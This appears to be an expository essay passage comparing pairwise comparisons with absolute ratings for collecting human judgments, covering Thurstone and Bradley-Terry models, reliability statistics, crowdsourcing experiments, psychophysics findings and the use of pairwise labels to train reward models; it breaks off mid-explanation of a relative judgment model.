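# Comparative judgment versus absolute rating, and the choice of pairwise labels for reward models

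## Two ways of asking people how good something is

Absolute rating and comparison are two ways of collecting people's judgments of quality. To rate an item, a judge considers it on its own and gives it a score or category, such as 4 out of 5. To compare two items, a judge decides which is better. Examiners, psychologists, survey researchers and employers have long used both methods, and AI developers now use both to collect people's opinions of the text and images their systems produce. Machine learning researchers also call ratings cardinal feedback and comparisons ordinal feedback. A ranking orders three or more items and breaks down into comparisons. For example, a judge who puts three essays in the order A, B, C has in effect placed A over B, A over C and B over C.

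Many people who use comparisons believe that humans are better at comparing things than at rating them one at a time. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, trace the idea to a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone and say that people are consistent in relative judgments and inconsistent in absolute ones. For example, people's estimates of how heavy one object is will vary, but people agree on which of two objects is heavier. In education, the idea has led to an assessment method called comparative judgement (CJ), in which teachers look at two pieces of student work at a time and choose, for instance, "the better writing". A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each piece. Weight is an easy case, though, because it is a single physical quantity, while an essay or a chatbot's answer can be better in one respect and worse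 in another.

### The same answers, scored and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early, fairly small chatbot model. One prompt contained a long paragraph about the video game series Age of Empires and a question about what Age of Empires is. Answer 1 condensed the paragraph, Answer 2 repeated it almost word for word, and both broke off mid-sentence. Three people scored each answer from 1 to 7, and three other people compared the two.

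The raters gave answer 1 an average score of 5 and answer 2 an average of 4. One rater gave answer 2 a score of 2 because it "simply copies the input", another gave it a 4 for showing no attempt at a summary, and the third gave it a 6 and complained only about the abrupt ending. Everyone in the group that chose between the two answers picked answer 2. Their written reasons all praised its detail, and none mentioned the copying.

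Two more prompts from the same study show the difference between the records more clearly. One was to write a sentence describing a restaurant from a short table of facts, and the other was to name Manchester United's leading goalscorer. For the goalscorer prompt, answer 1 correctly named Wayne Rooney, with 253 goals, and answer 2 named a Sir Ralph Chapman, with 414.

| Prompt | Scores for answer 1 | Scores for answer 2 | Votes in the comparison (answer 1 to answer 2) |
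|---|---|---|---|
| Age of Empires | 4, 6, 5 | 2, 6, 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Restaurant | 5, 7, 7 | 4, 4, 3 | 2 to 1 |
| Goalscorer | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 to 0 |

The last column shows the order within each pair and very little else. The Age of Empires and goalscorer votes were both unanimous, but the raters' scores differed by six points in the goalscorer pair and by one point in the Age of Empires pair, in the opposite direction from the vote. A vote also doesn't show whether the winner was any good. Lambert (2026) makes this point about training data in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training AI systems with human judgments. He writes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

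A score reflects both how good an answer seemed and the judge's severity, a stable tendency to score everything lower or higher than other judges do. Judging by the raters' comments, part of the spread from 2 to 6 on the copied answer came from what each rater noticed. Another part may have come from severity. A single 4 could mean that a strict judge approved or that a lenient judge was disappointed. Attaching words to the numbers helps somewhat. On Lambert's sample scale, a 3 means an acceptable answer with nothing special about it, but judges can still disagree about what is special. Jones and Davies point out that comparison removes the problem of severity, because strict and lenient judges alike can only choose one item or the other.

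In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in art. They had 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings. They note that an average of ratings mixes differences between paintings with differences in how experts use the scale. Comparisons avoid this mixing, but they give values in arbitrary units, with no set value that counts as good.

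### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when somebody repeats it or another judge makes it. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter of the American Educational Research Association (AERA) testing standards, counts variation between qualified raters as a source of error. Inter-rater agreement is agreement between different judges, and intra-rater agreement is one judge's agreement with their own earlier answers.

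*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that draw on stored facts about their users, provides an example of the intra-rater kind. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of cases where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

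Low agreement between judges can reflect differences in taste as well as mistakes, and a measure of agreement does not distinguish the two. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gathered 31,250 ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. Such requests have many good answers, and the judges often disagreed about which was better.

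Raw percentages can also overstate agreement. Artstein, writing on the labelling of text, describes two annotators who each mark about 200 words out of 19,000 and pick entirely different ones, yet still agree on 98% of the text. Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure works for any number of judges, tolerates missing answers, and on a numerical scale can treat a 1 against a 5 as a worse mismatch than a 4 against a 5. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case in which two judges sort ten items into two classes and agree on six of them. Alpha is only 0.095 because both judges used the same class for most items, so chance alone would have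 produced about 56% agreement.

Validity is how far a measurement captures the quality that its users want to measure, so the same score might be valid for fluency but not for accuracy. Suppose that three people who know nothing about football rate the Chapman answer without looking it up. It is fluent, specific and on topic, so each of them gives it a 6, and does so again a week later. They agree perfectly with one another and with their own earlier ratings, but all their scores are wrong as measures of accuracy. Their comparisons would also be wrong if all three found 414 goals more convincing than 253.

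Shared errors of this kind are a practical worry because hiring more judges does not cancel a bias that most of them have. Lambert's list of known biases in human preference data includes a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter users or agree with their beliefs.

### Where human labels enter a reward model

A reward model learns from human judgments to predict a score for an AI system's output, and developers use that score to train the system. Lambert describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of its answers and train the reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model produce many new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. In the second step, a person typically reads a prompt and two answers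 and picks one, and this recorded choice is called a pairwise label. Training pushes the reward model to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the difference between two scores to the chance that a judge prefers the first item. The trained reward model can score a single answer, although its training labels contained no scores. In the third step it scores answers that no person has read, so a habit that the labellers share can spread well beyond the answers they saw. Developers today also use labels from AI judges, and for tasks such as mathematics they can often check answers automatically, but Lambert reports that the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

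### Four claims in one

"People compare better than they rate" runs together four claims, and each needs its own test.

The claim closest to Thurstone's is that comparisons are more consistent per judgment. One way to test this is to ask the same people to do both tasks twice and see which answers change less. The raw results are hard to compare, though, because a comparison has two possible outcomes, or three with ties, and a 7-point rating has seven, so a judge who answers at random will repeat a comparison far more often than a rating. Correcting for chance helps, but the two figures still aren't fully equivalent, because the analyst has to decide how much a near miss on the rating scale should count. One set of ratings in Krippendorff's guide gives an alpha of 0.74 if every mismatch counts the same and 0.85 if larger numerical gaps count for more. The choice of pairs also affects consistency,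 and an experimenter can raise the consistency of comparisons simply by pairing good items with bad ones. Jones and Davies observe that decisions are more consistent when the items are more varied, and the 74% and 59% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit that.

A person may well choose between two essays faster than they can settle on a mark for one, and Jones and Davies say that comparing usually needs no training. But comparing can take more judgments. If one examiner marks each of a hundred essays once, that makes a hundred judgments. The same essays form 4,950 possible pairs, and although a sample of the pairs is enough, the common guideline that Jones and Davies cite is ten comparisons per essay, or 1,000 in all. Comparing can therefore be faster per judgment but take longer to produce a full set of scores.

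A related claim is that comparisons give a more accurate scale for the same effort. Accuracy here means how closely the final scores match each item's latent quality, the unobserved value that researchers assume underlies its ratings and its wins and losses. Individual ratings could be noisier than individual comparisons and still give a more accurate scale, since each rating can carry more information than a choice between two items. It is also easy to accidentally compare the two methods on unequal amounts of work. The experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues made 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons, about twelve times as many, so the researchers ran separate checks with equal numbers of judgments.

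The remaining claim is about validity, that comparisons better measure what they are meant to measure. A judge who always picks the longer answer is consistent and quick, and with enough pairs will produce a very precise scale of length. Detecting this problem requires evidence from outside the judging. Jones and Davies describe one such check, by Bisson and colleagues, on comparative judgement scores for mathematics. Students' mathematics grades predicted the scores and their English grades did not, which suggests that the judges were not just rewarding good prose. To show that comparison is more valid than rating, a study would have to apply the same check to ratings of the same work. For open-ended requests like those that Jiang and colleagues studied, there may be no single right thing to measure, because people want different answers.

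### The question about reward models

According to Lambert, developers usually train reward models on comparisons and keep any ratings they collect as supplementary information. Even when labellers can mark an answer as much better or slightly better, developers have often discarded the degree of preference before training. Reward models can also be trained on ratings. Bansal and colleagues trained one to predict scores on the 1 to 7 scale and another on pairwise labels, and both improved the chatbot's answers.

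Pairwise labels became the standard even though ratings were available. Developers may have relied on older research about human judgment, run their own trials, or chosen the labels that were easiest to collect and fit into training. Whether the older research would have justified the choice is a separate question, because a finding that supports one of the four claims can leave the other three open.

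## How comparisons become scores, and when they should beat ratings

To turn comparisons into a score for each item, a researcher needs many comparisons and a model that links an item's latent quality to its chance of winning. The two dominant models come from Thurstone's 1927 paper and a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The mathematics of these models also shows what comparisons gain and lose relative to ratings, which gives some idea of when comparisons should produce more accurate scores.

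### The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

Thurstone started from the idea that the same thing does not make the same impression every time. A teacher may think slightly better of an essay on Monday than on Tuesday. In his model, each impression equals the item's latent quality plus random noise, and a judge who sees two items picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. The weaker item therefore wins almost half the time if the two are nearly equal and hardly ever if they are far apart, so we can estimate the distance between them from the proportion of wins.

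Thurstone put this into a formula in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the latent qualities of the two items, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the impressions they make, and r is the correlation between those impressions. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. The term x₁₂ converts the proportion of comparisons that item 1 wins into a position on the normal curve. If item 1 wins 84% of the time, x₁₂ is 1, because 84% of a normal curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its mean. S₁ then exceeds S₂ by one standard deviation of the difference between the impressions. If each item wins half the time, x₁₂ is 0 and S₁ equals S₂.

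With separate noise for every item and a separate correlation for every pair, the full law has more unknowns than a set of win proportions can settle. Thurstone, in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, compared two simpler versions: Case III, which lets the noise differ from item to item, and Case V, which makes it equal for all of them. Most later work uses Case V. If a and b are the latent qualities of items A and B, it gives

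P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the difference and Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. Equal noise is a substantive assumption. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, raters disagreed widely about the copied Age of Empires answer but not about the correct goalscorer, so some answers probably do make more variable impressions than others.

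The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The Bradley-Terry model is easier to work with because the difference in quality between two items is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If each item's strength is the exponential of its quality, A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item twice as strong as another has odds of 2 to 1 and wins two thirds of the time. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, suggest that education researchers favour this model because it belongs to the Rasch family, which they already use to score tests. They also point out that it is the only such model in which each item's total number of wins, once the researcher knows which items were compared with which, contains all the information the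 data hold about the scores.

### Fitting scores to a table of wins

Suppose that judges compare three essays and see each pair 15 times.

| Essay | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| B | 6 | – | 9 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 6 | – | 8 |

The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that would have made these results most probable. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are the scores at which every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Software finds them by repeated adjustment, but here it is easy to check a guess. If the strengths are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, A should win two thirds of its 15 meetings with B and four fifths of its 15 meetings with C, for a total of 10 + 12 = 22 wins. B should win 5 + 10 = 15, and C should win 5 + 3 = 8. All three totals match the table, so the guess is right.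 The scores are the logarithms of the strengths: 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

The fit doesn't reproduce every cell. A beat B 9 times where the fit predicts 10, and beat C 13 times where it predicts 12. With only one score per essay, odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C force odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, and the model treats any remaining difference as chance. This can hide a real pattern. If A usually beat B, B usually beat C and C usually beat A, all by the same margin, the three essays would get identical scores. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) uses the term weak stochastic transitivity for the condition that rules out such cycles, which is that the items can be ordered so that the higher one in any pair wins at least half the time. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models both assume this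 condition.

Fitting the Thurstone model to the same table gives scores of 0.43, 0 and −0.43. These differ from the Bradley-Terry scores because the unit is one standard deviation of noise, but the two models make nearly the same predictions. A has a 67% chance of beating B under either model, and its chance of beating C is 81% under Thurstone and 80% under Bradley-Terry. Telling the models apart would take far more than 45 comparisons, so researchers usually choose whichever is more convenient.

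Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 fit the table exactly as well as 101.39, 100.69 and 100. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) fixes the level in a standard way, by requiring the scores to sum to zero, which would make them 0.69, 0 and −0.69 here. Because that zero is only a convention, the scores can't show whether any of the essays is good.

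The unit is also relative, because doubling both the qualities and the noise leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A gap between two scores therefore shows how reliably these judges could tell the essays apart. More careful judges would produce larger gaps for the same essays.

Comparisons also have to connect the items. If judges compare A only with B, and C only with D, their judgments don't show how A or B compares with C or D. Even when the pairs connect all the items, the choice of pairs affects accuracy. Shah and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, total squared error grows with the square of the number of items if the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, but at least with the cube if the items form a chain in which each is compared only with its neighbours. When they tested five arrangements with paid online workers, covering all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain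 gave the largest.

An item that wins every comparison causes a different problem. Raising its score always improves the fit, so its estimated score is infinite. Hamilton and Tawn note that this happens often in comparative judgment, which typically involves many items and few judgments of each. A common software fix subtracts 0.3 from the wins of an unbeaten item, so 10 wins out of 10 count as 9.7. It adds 0.3 to the wins of an item that lost every time, and makes smaller adjustments to the items in between. In Hamilton and Tawn's simulations, this worked well when the pairs were random, but not when items met opponents with similar records. The resulting bias can also inflate scale separation reliability, the estimated share of the variance in comparative judgment scores that is not estimation error.

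### What comparing does about severity

Ratings need a model too, and a simple one is

rating = latent quality + judge's severity + noise

where severity is negative for a strict judge and positive for a lenient one. Suppose that two essays are one point apart in quality, that severity has a standard deviation of 1 across judges, and that the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.7. If a different judge rates each essay, the difference between the two ratings has an average of 1 and a variance of 1² + 1² + 0.7² + 0.7² = 2.98. Its standard deviation is therefore 1.73. The better essay gets the higher rating with probability Φ(1/1.73), or about 72%.

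If one judge rates both essays, the judge's severity affects both ratings equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The noise left in the difference has a standard deviation of 0.99, so the chance of ordering the essays correctly rises to Φ(1/0.99), or about 84%.

A judge who compares the essays also gets the order right 84% of the time if their impressions are as noisy as those ratings. The whole improvement from 72% to 84% comes from having the same person judge both essays. Asking that person for a choice instead of two numbers improves accuracy only if it makes their impressions less noisy.

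Researchers can also remove severity from ratings after collecting them. The simplest way is to subtract each judge's average from that judge's ratings. If a strict judge gives three essays 2, 3 and 4 and a lenient judge gives them 4, 5 and 6, both sets become −1, 0 and 1. Full standardising also divides by each judge's spread, which corrects for judges who use only the middle of the scale. The correction is imperfect when judges see different items, because a judge with a weak batch looks strict, but it still recovers most of the loss. If each judge in the earlier example had rated ten essays drawn at random from a pool whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, subtracting the averages would raise the 72% to about 81%.

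An experiment that tests comparisons against raw ratings from different judges may therefore measure only the error from not correcting for severity. Comparisons still have the practical advantage of needing no correction, so they work even when each judge sees only one pair. They also work when a judge grows stricter over an afternoon, whereas subtracting the judge's average rating for the whole afternoon doesn't remove that change.

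### The cost of keeping only the winner

A judge who compares two essays may well notice how much better one is, but the data record only which essay the judge chose. Statisticians can calculate how much is lost using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown number. If one kind of judgment contains half as much information as another, it takes twice as many judgments of that kind to reach the same precision.

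Suppose that the judge's impression of the difference between two items is the true difference plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Recording the size of that impression gives information of 1/σ² about the true difference. Recording only its sign keeps a fraction of this equal to

φ(x)² / (Φ(x)(1 − Φ(x)))

where x is the true difference divided by σ and φ is the height of the normal curve. At a tie, φ(0)² is 1/(2π) and the bottom of the fraction is 1/4, so the comparison keeps 2/π, or about 64%. The fraction falls quickly as the items move apart.

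| True gap, in standard deviations of noise | Chance that the better item wins | Share of the information that a comparison keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% |
| 1 | 84% | 44% |
| 2 | 98% | 13% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.5% |

Near a tie, about 1.6 comparisons give as much information as one graded difference. At a gap of two standard deviations, it takes nearly eight, because a predictable result gives little information about the size of the gap. Similarly, in the Bradley-Terry model, the information per comparison is p(1 − p), where p is one item's chance of winning, so an even match gives 0.25 and a match with a 90% favourite gives 0.09. Adaptive methods therefore pair items that seem close in quality, although Hamilton and Tawn found that this can bias the scores.

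Less noise doesn't always produce better scores. A perfectly consistent judge would choose the better item every time, whether it was slightly better or far better, so their choices would give a perfect order but no distances. The models can measure distance only because judges make mistakes, and make fewer when the gap is wide. This loss matters only to someone who needs to know how far apart the items are.

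Near a tie, a comparison can make up for the lost information if its noise is about 20% lower than that of the difference between two ratings, since the square root of 2/π is 0.80. Comparisons therefore give better distances than ratings with severity removed only if people compare more precisely than they would by rating both items and subtracting. Experiments are needed to tell whether they do.

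### Seven tasks, rated and compared

If people compare two items by privately rating each one, comparisons can never beat ratings. Scores of 5 and 4 can be converted into a win for the first item, but that conversion discards the scores, and by the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information to it. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people do compare items this way.

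They set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and recruited 100 workers for each. Each worker earned 20 cents and was randomly given either the rating version or the comparison version. In the distance task, for example, raters estimated the miles between two American cities, while the others chose which of two pairs of cities was farther apart. Other workers judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the number of spelling mistakes in paragraphs and the pitch of piano notes. In the last two tasks, workers gave their opinions on the quality of advertising taglines and the relevance of image search results.

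To score both versions the same way, the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. They checked which of a worker's answers to consecutive questions was higher and counted a tie as half an error. Taglines and search results had no correct answers, so their "error" is the rate at which answers disagreed with one another. The times are medians for a whole session.

| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Time, comparisons | Time, ratings |
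|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparisons had lower error than ratings in all seven tasks. Rater severity can't explain this, because both ratings in a converted pair came from the same worker, so any severity cancelled out. Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare by first rating each item, so the data-processing argument fails. But some of the gap may come from how ties were scored. Raters who gave two items the same number got half an error, while workers in the comparison version always had to choose.

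The most striking result, for city distances, mostly disappeared in the journal version that Shah and colleagues published in 2016. The rating error there is 20% instead of 46%, which cuts the advantage of comparisons from 29 percentage points to 3. The rating error for spelling falls from 46% to 42%, which leaves a gap of 2 points. The result for taglines reverses, with 44% disagreement among comparisons and 42% among ratings. The gaps for circles and piano notes remain large, at 11 and 9 points.

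Rastogi and colleagues reanalysed six of the tasks, leaving out the circles, to test whether direct comparisons and converted ratings had the same underlying win probabilities. Across all six tasks together, they did not. A difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. When each task was tested separately, only the age task showed a clear difference. City distances, once the leading example, had a p-value of 0.75, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large three times out of four. The single-task tests have less data and could miss modest differences, and none of the tests shows which format is more accurate.

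### Were the comparisons faster?

Shah and colleagues took the much shorter comparison sessions in every task as evidence that comparisons are quicker, but those sessions contained fewer judgments. For the age task, Rastogi and colleagues report 225 comparisons and 275 pairs converted from ratings. That makes 500 pairs from 100 workers, so each worker must have supplied five pairs. Workers making comparisons made five choices, while workers giving ratings rated all ten photographs. The totals for the other tasks imply the same two-to-one ratio. Dividing the journal version's times by these counts gives the following figures.

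| Task | Comparisons per session | Ratings per session | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 5 | 10 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| City distances | 8 | 16 | 10.5 | 9.0 |
| Spelling mistakes | 4 | 8 | 79 | 66 |
| Piano notes | 5 | 10 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| Taglines | 5 | 10 | 50 | 34 |
| Search results | 10 | 20 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

Ratings were faster per judgment in four of the six tasks, and in the other two the difference was less than a second. The journal version also corrects session times from the 2014 version, from 144 to 316 seconds for spelling comparisons and from 305 to 144 seconds for distance ratings. With the 2014 times, comparisons would have looked nearly twice as fast as ratings in both tasks. Any time spent reading instructions counts slightly against comparisons in these averages, because it is spread over fewer judgments.

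Whether comparisons save time depends on what the researcher wants. If the researcher only needs to know which photograph in each of five pairs shows the older person, five comparisons take 31 seconds and ten ratings take 70. But the ten ratings also put all 45 possible pairs in order, while the five comparisons don't show how photographs from different pairs compare until other workers' choices link them.

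### The theorem on when comparisons win

Lower error per judgment does not guarantee better scores, because each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore asked in 2014 which method gives the smaller error once a researcher has combined many judgments. Suppose that there are d items, with latent qualities between −B and B, and a large budget of n judgments. The theorem concerns the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method of estimation can achieve. With the ratings spread evenly over the items and noise of standard deviation σc in each, the average squared error per item is exactly

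dσc² / n

For 100 items, 1,000 ratings and noise of 0.7, that is 0.049. If the researcher instead spreads n comparisons evenly over all pairs, with noise of standard deviation σo, the error lies somewhere between

0.0008κ × dσo² / n and (5/κ²) × dσo² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σo)(1 − Φ(2B/σo)). This κ is the p(1 − p) of the most lopsided match possible, between an item at B and one at −B, and it shrinks as that match becomes a foregone conclusion.

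The number of items and the number of judgments enter all these expressions in the same way, so once there is enough data for the theorem to apply, collecting more does not change which method is better. That depends only on the two noise levels and the range of quality. Shah and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try both methods on a few items with known answers, measure the noise in each, and use comparisons if their noise is low enough.

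The theorem gives only a very loose threshold for "low enough". Since κ can't exceed 1/4, the factor 5/κ² is at least 80, so the theorem guarantees a win for comparisons only if ratings are at least nine times as noisy. If the comparison noise equals B, ratings would have to be about 100 times as noisy. A guaranteed win for ratings in that case requires comparisons to be more than 200 times as noisy. Almost any real task falls between these limits. The 2016 version leaves the exact boundary open. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, by Lee and Courtade, later raised the lower bound, which helps identify cases where ratings win but not cases where comparisons do.

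The information calculation gives a more usable threshold when all the items are nearly tied. With equal numbers of judgments, comparisons beat ratings if σo is below about 1.13σc. The difference between two ratings has noise of √2σc, or about 1.41σc, so the threshold is the same 20% reduction as before. The preprint of the journal paper inferred from the experiments that σo is typically below σc, which would meet the threshold. The published version claims only that σo is below √2σc, which does not guarantee that it is below 1.13σc.

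The journal version's error rates allow a rough check of whether real tasks reach the 20%. If all the pairs in a task were equally hard, the circle error rates of 6% for comparing and 17% for subtracting ratings would mean that comparing was 39% less noisy. The reduction would be 34% for piano notes, 20% for spelling, 15% for ages and 12% for distances. Circles and piano notes are well above 20%, ages and distances are below it, and spelling could be on either side because the published percentages are rounded. These figures are approximate because real pairs vary in difficulty, and 20% is a lenient standard because comparisons lose more information when the items are not close.

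The theorem also has no separate term for severity, so any severity left in the ratings counts as part of σc. In the earlier example, leaving it in raises the variance of a rating from 0.49 to 1.49. That alone triples the error of the ratings and could easily determine whether comparisons beat them.

### Scores from five workers

Shah and colleagues also compared the final scores directly for the three tasks where this was possible. They drew five workers at random from each version of a task, fitted the Thurstone model to the comparisons and the simple rating model to the ratings, and repeated this 100 times. The rating model in effect averages the five workers' numbers for each item, without adjusting for how widely each worker spreads their guesses. The researchers then rescaled both sets of scores, and the true values, to run from −1 to 1, which supplied the zero point and unit that comparisons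 alone can't provide.

They measured accuracy with squared error, which depends on the distances between items, and Kendall's tau, which depends only on their order. Tau is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order.

| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Kendall's tau, comparisons | Kendall's tau, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
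| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave a better order than ratings in all three tasks. They also gave smaller squared errors for distances and piano notes. For spelling, the squared error was 0.008 smaller with ratings, but this is best treated as a tie because the standard deviations across the 100 runs were 0.12 for comparisons and 0.21 for ratings. The comparison results used about half as much data, since each comparison session had half as many judgments.

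The piano result is the more trustworthy of the two wins on squared error. For distances, the 2016 version repeats the five-worker figures from 2014 even though it revises the raw rating error from 46% to 20%. A Kendall's tau of 0.085 means the averaged ratings put only about 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits a raw error of 46%, but it would be strange if individual workers ordered 80% of their pairs correctly and the average of five workers did little better than chance. The raw figure covers only consecutive questions, so both numbers could be right. More likely, the five-worker estimate still contains whatever problem the 2016 version fixed in the raw errors, and it probably overstates how badly ratings did.

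## What psychophysics found about judging one stimulus at a time

Psychophysics is the study of how physical quantities, such as the loudness of a sound, relate to what people perceive. Each stimulus in its experiments has a known value and every answer is right or wrong, so the results show how well people judge single items when taste plays no part. The assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt later drew on this work to argue that examiners should compare scripts instead of marking them.

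### Naming tones by number

In an absolute identification task, the stimuli differ in only one respect, such as pitch or length, and each is numbered by rank. The experimenter presents them one at a time in random order. The participant names each one's number and then usually learns the right answer. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) ran a typical version with students. One group heard ten tones, starting at 600 Hz and rising in steps of 12%, and pressed a number key after each of 840 presentations.

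Researchers usually measure performance in bits, which express how far an answer narrows down the stimulus. One bit is enough to identify one of two equally likely stimuli, two bits one of four, and three bits one of eight.

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) collected the early results. In Pollack's study of pitch, listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more. Identifying fourteen tones perfectly would have conveyed 3.8 bits, but the information in the listeners' answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying about six tones perfectly. Judgments of other quantities had similar limits.

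| What people judged | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness | 1.9 | 4 |
| Size of a square | 2.2 | 5 |
| Loudness | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | about 10 |

The quantities Miller listed averaged 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. A longer list by Stewart and colleagues runs from 1.5 bits for the strength of a smell to 4.5 bits in one study of the angle of a line.

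A finer response scale does not raise the limit. In the pointer experiment, observers who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed no more information than observers who could name only the positions used in the experiment. Miller thought Pollack's result supported psychologists' habit of using seven-point rating scales, at least for pitch.

Practice can raise the limit, though researchers long thought it barely could. Dodds, Donkin and colleagues (2009), in *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification*, cite an earlier experiment in which 12,000 trials and cash incentives improved performance by only 8.5%. In their own study, six people practised on 30 line lengths over ten sessions, with two attempts at each line. By the end, their answers conveyed 0.84 bits more, equivalent to about 1.8 times as many categories, and the participants were still improving. Another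 group judged the distance between two dots in a dark room, without the edge of the screen as a guide, and gained 0.55 bits. Experienced examiners may therefore do better than Miller's figures suggest.

### Wider spacing and side-by-side judgments

Spacing the stimuli further apart does little to raise the limit, so the limit does not seem to come mainly from neighbouring stimuli being too alike. Miller reports that Pollack could change the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 with hardly any effect on the information conveyed. Listeners who could identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another could not identify all ten together. In experiments by Stewart and colleagues, ten tones spaced 6% apart gave 1.26 bits and ten spaced 12% apart gave 1.41 bits. A later experiment with 25% steps also gave 1.41 bits. Spacing matters more when the stimuli are so close that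 people struggle to hear any difference.

People do far better when they only have to detect a difference. According to Stewart and colleagues, numerical estimates of magnitude are typically about a hundred times as variable as judgments in tests of the smallest difference that people can detect. This gap is weaker evidence for comparing over rating than it seems, because the two tasks differ in more than the number of stimuli shown. In an experiment by Lacouture and Marley, people told stimuli 5 and 6 apart almost perfectly when the set contained only those two, and much less well when it also contained others. They saw one stimulus at a time in both cases, so the extra errors must have come from the larger number of possible answers.

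A choice between two items also conveys at most one bit, while a single identification of a tone conveys up to about 2.5 bits. Comparing helps people tell neighbouring tones apart. Someone who sorts ten tones into six rough classes will often confuse tone 5 with tone 6, and a direct comparison would settle which is higher. They will almost never confuse tone 2 with tone 9, so comparing those two adds very little. This agrees with the earlier calculation that comparisons are most informative near a tie.

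### How earlier stimuli affect an answer

Answers in these experiments also depend on earlier stimuli. People give a number too close to that of the previous stimulus, an effect called assimilation. For example, they tend to underestimate a medium tone that follows a quiet one. Stimuli from two or more trials back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong sequence effects.

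Ward and Lockhead tested where assimilation comes from by removing the stimuli. Participants guessed a number on each trial and then saw the "correct" answer. Their guesses still moved towards the previous trial's "correct" answer, but not towards their own previous guess.

Sequence effects are a problem for ratings because a judge can give the same item a different score if its neighbours change. Subtracting each judge's average doesn't correct this, since the error varies from item to item. Giving each judge a different random order at least turns the error into noise that shrinks as more judges rate each item. Comparisons may not avoid the problem entirely, because assimilation also appears when people judge the relative intensity of two stimuli.

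### The relative judgment model

Most models of absolute identification assume that people remember the stimuli, or the boundaries between categories, and check each new stimulus against that memory. Stewart and colleagues proposed that people instead judge each stimulus against the previous one. For example, a listener who hears tones 9, 3 and 5 from a set of ten, with feedback after each, would judge tone 3 against tone 9 and tone 5 against tone 3.

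When tone 5 arrives, the listener perceives how far it lies from tone 3. The model gives this difference as

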